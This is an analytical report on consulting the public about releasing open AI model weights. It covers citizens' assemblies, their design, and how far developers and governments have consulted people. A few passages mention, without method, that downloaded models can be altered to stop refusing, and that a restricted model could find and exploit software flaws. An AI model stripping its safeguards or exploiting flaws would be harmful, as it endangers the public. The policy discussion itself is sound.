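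These results do not show that informed citizens would be more relaxed about open release. Neither questionnaire is known to have covered it, and there was no comparison group to show how much of the change was due to deliberation. Trying out useful applications for a weekend could itself improve people's opinion of AI. Greater trust did not make the Belgian members less willing to regulate. They were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked for a stricter classification.

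Deliberative polls are better suited to measuring changes of view. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on one in October 2023, with participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It was about how AI chatbots should behave, including how human-like they should be. The lab later ran an Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum with several companies on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Neither poll was about open release, although Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when the first took place, so the changes of view they measured concern the conduct of AI products.

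### Other exercises with AI companies

Companies have generally asked the public how their models should behave, not who should be able to download them. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), from one of those teams, reports 75 to 81 per cent support for the policy guidelines that its participants helped develop. Support was at least 70 to 75 per cent in every group it examined, by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. This shows that people with different politics can agree on rules for AI, but those rules were about how an AI assistant should respond to users.

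Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on a similar question, with about a thousand Americans helping to write a set of principles for a model to follow, according to the project's *Alignment Assemblies*. The same programme included an exercise with Creative Commons, which provides licences that let people share their work freely. Participants considered how Creative Commons should respond when developers train AI on openly licensed work. The exercise centred on the openness of training material rather than of finished models, and someone who wants such work to remain free for training could still oppose publishing the model.

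In the public consultation before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, thousands of people submitted ideas online about making AI serve the public good and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers did not ask specifically about open release, though contributors could have raised it themselves. Because contributors chose to take part, the votes do not show how a cross-section of the public would decide.

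The Collective Intelligence Project launched its Global Dialogues at the same summit. Its announcement, *Global Dialogues*, listed "how and when to release models" first among the choices that deserved input from the wider public. But none of the first-year results the project highlighted is about releasing models. One, for example, is that 58 per cent of participants said AI could make better decisions than local politicians. The sixth dialogue, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, was about AI agents.

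The size of the Global Dialogues is uncertain. *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants in 2025, while the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives sample sizes for three rounds, each with between 986 and 1,065 participants. At that rate, six or seven rounds would have reached about 6,000 to 7,500 people, so the lower figure is more plausible unless the higher one includes other exercises.

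Adding a question on open weights to a future round would be fairly easy, because the project invites outside organisations to submit questions. Its partners in 2025 included Mozilla and the French developer Mistral AI, which both favour open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. Sessions last an hour at most, which is too short for a thorough briefing, but before answering, participants could at least learn that nobody can take back weights once they are published.

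## Designing a citizens' assembly on a release decision

No panel has yet considered whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, so organisers have no earlier design to copy. They would still follow the usual steps of framing a question, drawing members by lot, briefing them, letting them deliberate, collecting a recommendation and obtaining an official reply. Model weights complicate each step, mainly because nobody can undo a release and most members will never have thought about one.

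### Whether voters want a say

A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters suggests that public involvement is popular. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast.

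The poll's sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, had an interest in this result. Bores is a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and lost a congressional primary in 2026. According to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026), the organisation is called Who Decides and opened the day before Semafor published the results. It has raised $10 million and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027.

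If the question used the same contrast as Semafor's summary, it was also easy to answer, since few people would choose the billionaires. Voters might have answered differently if the alternative had been independent experts, whom Americans trust more than government or industry to regulate AI. "A say" could also mean electing a candidate who promises stricter laws. AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so those who support the principle may not be very willing to give up several weekends. The acceptance rates in Switzerland and Belgium, 2.5 and 7.2 per cent, are a better guide to their willingness.

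### From the question to the official reply

The question should name a capability rather than a particular model, which will be out of date within months. It should also ask members to compare the model with what people can already download. The hardest part is wording the question so that it doesn't presuppose an answer. For example, "What tests should open models pass?" assumes that some test would be enough, and "How should we stop dangerous releases?" assumes that stopping them is worth losing the benefits of release. Evaluators of the Global Assembly on the climate crisis thought its framing might have steered members towards limiting climate change and away from adapting to it. A question about weights could similarly steer members towards misuse and away from the concentration of power.

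A small group of people who care a great deal about release can end up overrepresented in an assembly. If 1 per cent of adults build things with open-weight models and are ten times as likely as others to accept an invitation, they would make up about 9 per cent of the volunteers, or nine members of an assembly of 100 instead of one. Opponents of release can also be eager to take part. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *world citizen assembly about ai announcement*, advised readers who might join such an assembly to coordinate with experts to flag "common errors and misconceptions on the pro-safety side". Inviting random addresses, instead of letting anyone sign up, makes this kind of organising much harder. Organisers can also ask volunteers about their work and their attitude to AI, and balance the final draw on both.

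The briefing has to be more technical than the one in Belgium, because members cannot judge a release without knowing what people can do with downloaded weights. A demonstration would probably teach this faster than a lecture. Members could give a downloaded model a harmless request that it refuses, then try the same request on a copy that an engineer has altered to stop it refusing. They should also see what a hospital or a small company can do with the same files without sending data to anyone.

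Whoever writes the briefing material can steer the result, because members who are new to the subject know too little to challenge it. The best safeguard is to have a supporter and an opponent of open release write it together, with each able to block a sentence, and to publish it before the first meeting. Where they cannot agree on a fact, the briefing should give both versions. Members also need to be able to call witnesses the organisers did not choose. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes a plan for an American public assembly on AI in which expert witnesses write short memos, present them and take questions. Surveys before and after the assembly would measure what members had learned, but nobody would have to pass a test to vote.

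Organisers can check for steering by having half the members hear the case for openness first while the other half hear the case against it first. With 50 people in each half, though, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large effect.

During deliberation, members have to weigh modest benefits that are fairly certain against a disaster that may never happen. Simple arithmetic can help them see where they disagree. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of publishing a model, *p* the chance that it is dangerous enough to cause a loss *L*, and *d* the chance that testing would reveal the danger. Delaying publication for *m* months of testing loses about *mb* in benefits and prevents an average loss of *pdL*, so testing is worthwhile if *pdL* exceeds *mb*. If *L* is 1,000 times *b*, *p* is 1 per cent and *d* is one half, testing is worth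 a delay of up to five months.

Experts can estimate *p* and *d*, although they will disagree. Members are as well qualified as anyone to judge how many months of ordinary benefits a disaster outweighs, because that is a question of values. Some may refuse to trade deaths against convenience, and a facilitator should let them say so instead of pressing them for a number.

The assembly's recommendation has to work for models that did not exist when members wrote it. To be usable, it needs to state which capability it covers, what evidence is required, who gathers that evidence and what happens if it is inconclusive. A recommendation such as "Developers should release responsibly" would leave officials to decide all of this.

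The official reply is harder to secure than in most assemblies, because the developer usually decides whether to release the weights. A government can promise to answer each recommendation by a set date, but a reply that comes after the weights are online is of little use for that model. Before they start, the organisers therefore also need the government to promise to use its legal powers, or developers to promise to wait. Without either promise, an assembly can still inform public debate, but the organisers should tell members that this is all it can do.

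### Evidence too sensitive to show

The strongest evidence that a model is dangerous may be dangerous to share with an assembly. If 100 members saw a test showing how a model helps someone make a pathogen, they could learn the method and pass it on to the people they talk to. But if they couldn't see the evidence, they would have to trust descriptions of it from officials or companies, some of whom want a particular outcome.

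Members need to know who took the test, how much better people did with the model than without it, and how sure the testers are, but they rarely need the hazardous details. For example, testers could report that novices using the model completed six of ten steps in a laboratory task, compared with two for novices using a search engine, without naming the steps. Members could also choose two independent specialists, one suggested by each side, to read the full results in confidence and answer questions about them. Members should hear about any disagreement between the specialists.

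This works well when the assembly is setting a general rule, since invented results work as well as real ones. It works less well when members must decide about an actual model and specialists disagree about whether a secret test was sound, because members would then have to choose which specialist to believe.

### Releases that cross borders

A national assembly on releasing weights makes a choice for people in other countries, whom it does not represent, and the rule it sets does not bind foreign developers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI laboratories. If its 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and four American. Most members would come from countries that develop none of the leading models but would share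 the benefits and risks of releasing them. Organisers would have to make sure that members from countries with little free speech could say what they thought.

Verhulst and Chwalisz, writing for DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, prefer local deliberation to a global assembly on AI. Local deliberation suits decisions with local effects, such as whether a city's police should use facial recognition, but is less suited to a decision about releasing model weights because no town can contain the effects of a release.

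There are several ways to organise something in between. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies, 2024) uses interviews and workshops to set out options. It was written for Connected by Data, which had run the UK's People's Panel. Five practical proposals were presented at a discussion of these options in Washington in September 2024.

| Model | How it would work | Use for a question about weights |
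|---|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | Citizens examine what governments and scientists have produced | Good for testing a proposed threshold against published evidence |
| Independent global assembly | A worldwide panel deliberates outside any government's control | Best for a threshold meant to apply everywhere |
| Distributed dialogues | Groups in many places hold their own discussions | Good for finding out how a release affects different countries |
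| Technology-enabled collective intelligence | Large numbers of people contribute online | Good for collecting concerns, but too thin a briefing for a decision |
| AI topics within other deliberations | Organisers add AI to the agenda of another process | Poor, because weights take too long to explain |

The first two models suit the question best. Governments at a summit can respond directly to a review attached to it, but they also set the review's agenda. An independent assembly can set its own agenda, but nobody is obliged to respond to it. A sensible combination would start with dialogues in several countries, use them to decide what a global assembly should discuss, and present the assembly's conclusions at an intergovernmental meeting.

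The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, has a similar plan. It wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its 2026 report, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for linking local deliberation to global forums. Until something like this exists, a national assembly can at least hear witnesses from abroad, including someone whose country depends on free models and someone whose country has weak defences against cyberattack.

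### Models that appear faster than an assembly can meet

The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* marked the end of a three-month panel with three sessions, the last held in November 2026 with about 150 citizens. The French climate convention, which also had 150 members, met for seven long weekends, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. These durations don't include the months of preparation before members first meet.

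Developers can release models faster than a citizens' assembly can consider them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release about seven models during a three-month panel. Gemini models are closed, so an assembly on weights would have had no decision to make about them, but developers of open-weight models can also move quickly. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online 11 days after announcing the model. An assembly called on the day of the announcement would still have been waiting for replies to its invitations when the weights went online.

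Technology could save some of this time. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* estimates that organisers worldwide have run more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies, and accepts that they are slow and costly. Leaving transcription, translation and scheduling to AI takes almost nothing away from the deliberation. An AI summary of the evidence replaces some of the members' own thinking, which may be worth it when time is short. But DemNext argues that if AI takes over facilitating the discussion or making sense of the arguments, the exercise loses what makes it deliberation.

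Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a faster method, in which the leading companies use their own models to question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. This could collect a wide range of hopes and fears. On weights, though, it would bring back the problem of non-attitudes on a huge scale unless the models briefed people first. In that case, companies that sell closed models would be briefing the public on whether to allow open ones. Simulating citizens is faster still, but software that predicts opinions from people's past behaviour has little relevant data on a subject most of them have never considered.

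None of these methods would reliably fit a proper deliberation into 11 days. The assembly should instead write rules that officials can apply to each new model, so that it doesn't have to keep pace with releases.

### Rules in advance, or the single release

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and information that may be unsafe to share. In an emergency, officials should choose the response within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.

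Xiyue was writing about incidents and emergencies, but the argument also applies fairly well to a planned release. Whether a model can help a novice attack a power grid is a technical question, while how much help is too much is a judgement about acceptable risk. An assembly could decide once how much help is too much, leave officials to determine how much each model provides, and meet again a year later to check what the officials did.

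The opposite view is that the public should decide on individual releases because they are irreversible. Later review is useful for most policies because a government can reverse a bad decision. After a release of weights, reviewers could criticise the officials and change the next decision, but the model would still be in circulation. A general rule may also fail in the case that matters most. Members who set a threshold in the spring cannot foresee that a model crossing it in the autumn will be the best tool yet for finding new medicines. The officials who apply the rule may be under pressure from companies or from a government that wants to win the AI race. Landemore's proposal is partly in line with this view, since it would let a citizens' assembly influence the pace of AI development.

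These are good reasons to distrust a rule that runs without supervision, but not to have an assembly decide on every release. Most released models are well below any plausible threshold, and convening 100 people for each one would exhaust the volunteers and delay harmless models. Even for a powerful model, much of the dispute would be about test results that members would struggle to check.

The case for a public decision is strongest for the first model to cross a threshold and for any model whose tests leave real doubt. Such cases should be rare, and a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. An assembly could write a rule that keeps the weights private in these cases until a smaller panel of former members has met. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. This is more plausible when the members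 have already been briefed, since they might need only two weeks' notice and one weekend.

### A worked example

Suppose the US government convenes an assembly of 100 adults and promises to reply within eight weeks of its report. The members receive this question:

> Some AI models can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help. What evidence, if any, must exist before a company in this country may let anyone download such a model? You may decide that this should never be allowed, whatever the evidence, or that no evidence should be needed.

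To get 500 volunteers at the Swiss acceptance rate of about 2.5%, the organisers send 20,000 invitations to random addresses. From the volunteers, they draw 100 members and 20 reserves who match the population by age, sex, region, education, race and attitude to AI. Anyone who works for an AI developer is ineligible but may be a witness. The organisers pay members and cover their travel and childcare, because people who cannot afford to give up a weekend unpaid would otherwise drop out.

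| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 9 | Supporters and opponents of release agree the briefing; organisers invite and draw members |
| Week 10, first weekend | Members answer a survey, learn what weights are and try a downloaded model |
| Week 12, second weekend | Witnesses present and take questions |
| Week 14, third weekend | Members apply draft rules to invented models and call back witnesses |
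| Week 16, fourth weekend | Members amend the rules, vote and repeat the survey |
| Week 18 | The assembly publishes its report |
| Week 26 | The government replies to each recommendation |
| A year after the report | Thirty members return to review how officials applied the rules |

The assembly's four weekends span a little over six weeks, almost as long as Google took to release its four models. New models may therefore come out while the assembly is meeting, but this is not a problem because its question concerns a capability rather than a particular model.

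Each side chooses four witnesses. Supporters of openness might send Krikorian of Mozilla, along with a security researcher who needs weights to study attacks, the head of a small software firm, and a doctor whose hospital runs a model on its own machines. Opponents might send MacCarthy, who wants the law to forbid publishing models that fail their tests, along with a specialist in removing safeguards, an engineer from a water company, and the manager of a hospital that has suffered a cyberattack. A government tester explains what the tests can and cannot measure. Two witnesses come from abroad, and members choose two more after the second weekend.

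The recommendation takes the form of a rule with reasons attached. One possible result would be:

> A company may publish the weights only after testers it does not pay have tried the model with its safeguards removed and found that it adds little to what people can do with models already available. If the model finds serious flaws in widely used software, the software's makers must have 90 days to repair them before the release. If the testers disagree, the weights stay private until a recalled panel has decided. This rule ends after 18 months unless a new assembly renews it.

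Members vote on each sentence by secret ballot, and the report gives the counts and the minority's reasons. A sentence needs 60 votes to pass. A panel of 100 has a margin of error of at least about ten points, so 60 is roughly the lowest count at which a majority of a similarly briefed public would probably agree. The phrase "adds little" still needs a measure, so members would have to say which of the invented test results they would accept.

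If either side's representatives walk out of the talks on the briefing, the organisers should stop and start again, because the losing side will reject the result. It is also a bad sign if many members who began with doubts about AI drop out, since the remaining votes would overstate agreement. At the end, members should be able to explain in their own words why a release can't be undone and what users lose when a model stays closed. If many cannot, the assembly has recorded non-attitudes, answers from people who haven't formed a real opinion.

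Before the vote, organisers could test the draft rule by giving it to five officials, with the test results of ten invented models, and asking which models the company may publish. If the officials often disagree, the rule is too vague and would leave the decision to them. The process would fail most plainly if, after the report, the government let its eight weeks pass without a reply while a company published a model that the rule would have held back.

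## Judging how far developers consult the public before releasing weights

Developers usually decide whether to release a model's weights, so they are best placed to ask the public first. There is no public record of a leading developer doing so. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have consulted thousands of people on other questions about AI. Mistral and the main Chinese developers have taken questions and suggestions from their users. A small public consultation by one of these developers could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

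Companies launch most products without asking the public, and a developer that asks nobody may still make a good decision about a release. But developers like to say that "the community" helped shape a release, and readers need a way to judge such claims.

### Four tests of a consultation

1. Whom did the developer ask? Users cannot stand in for the public, and neither can whoever happens to fill in a form.
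2. Did it ask about release itself? "Which model should we open?" assumes that the company will open one.
3. Did the answers come before the decision? A company must have decided by the day it announces a release, and may have decided much earlier.
4. Could the answers have changed the decision? The company need not obey them, but some possible result should have led it to act differently. The best evidence is a promise it made beforehand or a plan it dropped afterwards.

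A consultation that never asked about release tells us nothing about consent to release, however well it does on the other tests.

| Case | Whom did the developer ask? | About release itself? | Before the decision? | Could it have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's poll on X, 2025 | Anyone on X | No, only which model to open | Possibly | Only the type of model |
| OpenAI's form and sessions, 2025 | Mostly developers | No | No | Only the model's design |
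| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Members of the public in four countries | No | No, Llama was already out | No |
| Moonshot's sessions on Reddit | Mostly developers | No | No | Only later models |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, about behaviour | Yes, for rules on behaviour | Yes, for some of those rules |
| Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos, 2026 | Testers, partners and US officials | Partly | Unclear | Possibly |

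### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

In early February 2025, OpenAI had not yet committed to publishing weights again. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when a Reddit user asked about it. Altman said that people at OpenAI were discussing the idea, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all of his colleagues agreed.

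On 18 February Altman polled users of X on a different question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source*, he asked whether it would be more useful for "our next open source project" to be a fairly small model at the level of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, or the best model that would fit on a phone. The o3-mini option was ahead with about 12 hours to go. Both options were open releases, so anyone who wanted neither could only abstain, and abstentions don't show up in the result. Asking which was more "useful" also encouraged voters to think about benefits rather than risks. People who vote in a technology executive's poll on X are also not a representative sample of the public.

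By 31 March OpenAI had made the main decision, which was to release an open-weight model. Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Release First Open-Weight Language Model Soon* reproduces the post in which Altman announced an open-weight reasoning model for "the coming months" and said the company wanted to ask developers how to make it "maximally useful". According to Slashdot, OpenAI invited developers, researchers and the broader community to fill in a form asking what they would like to see in the model and which open models they had used. Anyone could answer, but the question about past use means little to someone who has never used an open model. Crouse (2025) explains in *Developers Wanted* that people could also use the form to apply for feedback sessions.

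The sessions were to start in San Francisco and continue in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Altman said OpenAI was holding them because it still had "some decisions to make", according to Fidelity's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. Outsiders could therefore influence the model's features and perhaps its size, but not whether OpenAI would publish the weights, whether the model would be a reasoning model or roughly when it would come out. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). It is unclear how far the poll or the sessions influenced these sizes.

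A proper consultation on release would also have had to explain what OpenAI hoped to gain. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came to light in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit. In it, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, preferably before a competitor did. He thought this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new ventures to get funding. The email concerned an earlier plan, so it does not show why OpenAI released a model in 2025. But supporters of openness usually count competition among its benefits, so people asked to weigh those benefits would want to know if a developer saw an open release as a way to keep competitors out.

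### Meta and Mistral

Meta worked with Stanford on the October 2023 deliberative poll about chatbots, a much better method than a poll on X. There is no sign that Meta asked participants about its Llama models or consulted the public before publishing later versions.

Meta was willing to pay for public deliberation, so cost cannot be the only reason it left the release of weights off the agenda. It may have thought chatbots were a better subject because people could try one and form a view, whereas few had heard of weights in 2023.

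The French developer Mistral AI made openness a company policy from the start. When it published its 7B model, it promised to release "the strongest open models" alongside commercial ones. It also opened a GitHub repository and a Discord channel where users could discuss the models and get support. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was still committed to open source, while the company earned money from premium proprietary models. Mistral seems to have chosen which models to keep closed for commercial reasons, and there is no known consultation on that choice.

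Mensch does argue for openness in public, but mainly to customers. In a LinkedIn post described in The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, he warned businesses, perhaps rightly, that companies selling closed models can learn how their customers work and then compete with them. Because Mistral has a standing commitment, critics at least know in advance what they are objecting to, which they don't when a developer decides model by model.

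### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Among outsiders, Chinese officials have the clearest say over DeepSeek's releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Officials could presumably stop or delay a release by refusing registration. But registration is between a company and the state, and the report mentions no role for the public. DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, so at least some releases came before this registration.

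Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing the weights of its best models without any visible public consultation. Its top models had been closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max and said the weights would follow the next week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba does use outside feedback to improve its products. The description of a smaller open model from its Qwen team credits "direct feedback from the community", but the improvements it lists are stability and a better coding experience, which don't bear on whether to release weights.

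Moonshot AI holds question sessions on Reddit. Its *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap* covers a session about the Kimi K2 models, in which users asked about speed, image input and the design of the next model. Nobody in the recap asks whether Moonshot should publish weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* describes a three-hour session two days after K2.5's release, where developers wanted a version small enough to run on their own machines. The session came too late to affect K2.5, but Moonshot could consider the complaint for its next model.

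More recently, Moonshot has launched models on its own service and named a date for releasing the weights. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to release them by 4 November 2026 (Willison, 2026). Critics can try the model and raise objections before that date, but the company has already made a public commitment that would be awkward to break. Moonshot also has practical reasons to publish. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model.

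### Public input on how models behave

OpenAI and Anthropic have run more serious consultations on how a model should act. In 2023, OpenAI's "democratic inputs" grants funded ten teams to test methods. Anthropic went further by training an experimental model on a "constitution" of principles that about a thousand Americans had helped to write, so the public's answers changed that model's behaviour.

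OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the best-documented of these exercises. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. It turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

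This was a real consultation on model behaviour, and it had a visible effect. It also had limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. Staff chose the prompts, participants had to read English, and nobody asked them afterwards whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

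None of these programmes is known to have asked participants who should hold a model's weights. The answer affects how useful their results are, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop following the rules. OpenAI published its survey results on 27 August 2025, 22 days after releasing its open-weight model. A participant who ranked a cautious answer first might have objected to letting strangers remove that caution, while another might have welcomed the chance to adjust a model that was too cautious. The rankings don't measure how many people held either view.

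OpenAI has said that collective alignment and similar work help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a bigger claim than the survey supports, because participants judged a chatbot's answers, and OpenAI did not ask them who should be able to use or change the model.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos

A decision to hold a model back also affects the public, so it should face the same tests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview. The company does not publish the weights of its leading models, so the decision concerned access to its own service. It still matters for open release because anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to offer to ordinary customers has even more reason not to publish its weights.

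Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided to restrict the model. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic announced the restriction six weeks later. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks, did not require the restriction. The company therefore used its own judgement, so it matters more whom it consulted.

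Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and says that over 40 other organisations received access. It mentions continuing discussions with US officials but doesn't say whether these affected the decision. The evidence of consultation is better for the period before June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company had worked with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and that these conversations influenced the expansion.

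These groups know a lot about software security, and many of them stood to benefit from access. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. There is no sign that it asked a cross-section of those people whether to restrict the model or whom to give access to.

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The published results cover people's hopes, fears and views on regulation but include no question about releasing or withholding models. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. When Anthropic published the results in June 2026, it wrote that companies building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction.

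If asked, the public might well have supported holding back a model that is unusually good at hacking. Even some people who were denied access accepted the decision. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called it "a reasonable trade-off".

The US government has shown that outsiders can change a release plan. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6, a closed model, to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners. Center for American Progress quotes Altman's announcement of this "bad news" and reports that the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July. A CNBC story that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the White House had begun to decide which organisations get the newest models. A White House official denied this and said such decisions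 "rest entirely with the companies". Whichever account is right, OpenAI changed its plan after talking to officials, and neither account mentions asking the public.

### Why developers might not ask, and the replies

Developers seldom explain why they have not consulted the public about a release, but their statements about their decisions suggest some reasons, including urgency. Anthropic wrote in April that defenders needed "to act now", and in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Urgency is a better reason for restricting a model before consulting people than for publishing its weights, because a company can lift a restriction later but cannot take back published weights.

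Developers sometimes have enough time to consult the public before a release. OpenAI announced its open-weight model just over 18 weeks before releasing it, about as long as a citizens' assembly held over four weekends needs from first preparations to final report. A competitor may publish while a developer waits, but losing that lead mainly harms the company, so the public might reasonably care less about it than the developer does.

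Secrecy is a stronger reason not to consult the public in some cases. When Anthropic announced Mythos, many of the flaws the model had found were still open to attack. Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes of the details, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known. But a public panel could have considered whether a company should sell access to such a model without the panel seeing those details, and Anthropic described the model's abilities in general terms on the day it announced its decision. It later relaxed its confidentiality rules so that partners could share findings with regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, so at least some of the secrecy was temporary. Revealing an unreleased model early could still help competitors, although OpenAI accepted that risk with its open-weight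 model.

Developers can also argue that release decisions require expertise and that their own staff understand a model best. But how much risk to accept is not a technical question, and experts within the same company disagree about it. In July 2026, OpenAI signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. That same month, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". If expertise is a reason not to ask the public, it is also a reason to let outside experts decide. The Americans in Anthropic's survey seemed to value expertise, but they were almost three times as likely to trust independent experts as to trust AI companies.

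Finally, a developer may argue that users have already shown their support by downloading open models. Rai (2026) reports that people downloaded Alibaba's open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months. This argument has some force, because choosing a model takes more effort than answering a survey question, and people who use a model know something about it. But that is about 16 million downloads a day, and many are probably automated systems fetching the same files again. Downloads also come after the release, and they don't record the views of people who opposed it. The same reasoning would count everyone who pays for a closed model as an opponent of open weights, though many of them have probably never heard of the choice.

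## Judging how far governments consult the public on open weights

Governments have consulted the public about open weights more than developers have, but only one known consultation was devoted to the subject. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, invited anyone to comment on whether the government should restrict the weights of powerful models. Two years later the White House exempted American open-weight models from its new testing framework. It discussed the framework with companies but held no public consultation and did not publish the text.

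### What NTIA asked in 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights and to send the president a report with recommendations. NTIA (2024) announced the consultation on 21 February. The formal notice was due on 26 February, and people had 30 days from then, until about 27 March, to comment.

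The order limited the consultation to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The consultation therefore covered the models that people argue over and left out the small models on hosting sites.

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contains nine numbered questions with 39 lettered parts. NTIA first asks what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and whether weights count as widely available once 10,000 organisations have them, or a million. It also asks how the risks compare with those of closed models, what the benefits are, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public. Two parts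 cover whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards and whether particular people or organisations should be denied access. NTIA also asks what role, if any, the government should have in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights.

This wording left both answers open. The request's introduction describes the benefits before the risks and at greater length, but that probably influenced few commenters, most of whom already had a view. The difficulty of the questions mattered more. One is about barriers to interoperability between incompatible "open" licences, which few people outside the field could answer. Commenters could skip questions or raise their own points, but a worried parent would have found little in the document suited to a short reply.

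### Who replied, and which way they leaned

NTIA (2024) reported 332 written comments, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from duplicates or late arrivals, but 30 comments would not change the overall picture much.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, summarised 31 of the comments, 12 from companies and investors, including Meta, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Uber, and 19 from universities, nonprofits and trade groups. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked the government to base policy on marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add to what closed models already pose. Databricks, a data company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz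 warned that some AI companies might exaggerate the dangers of open models to protect themselves from competition.

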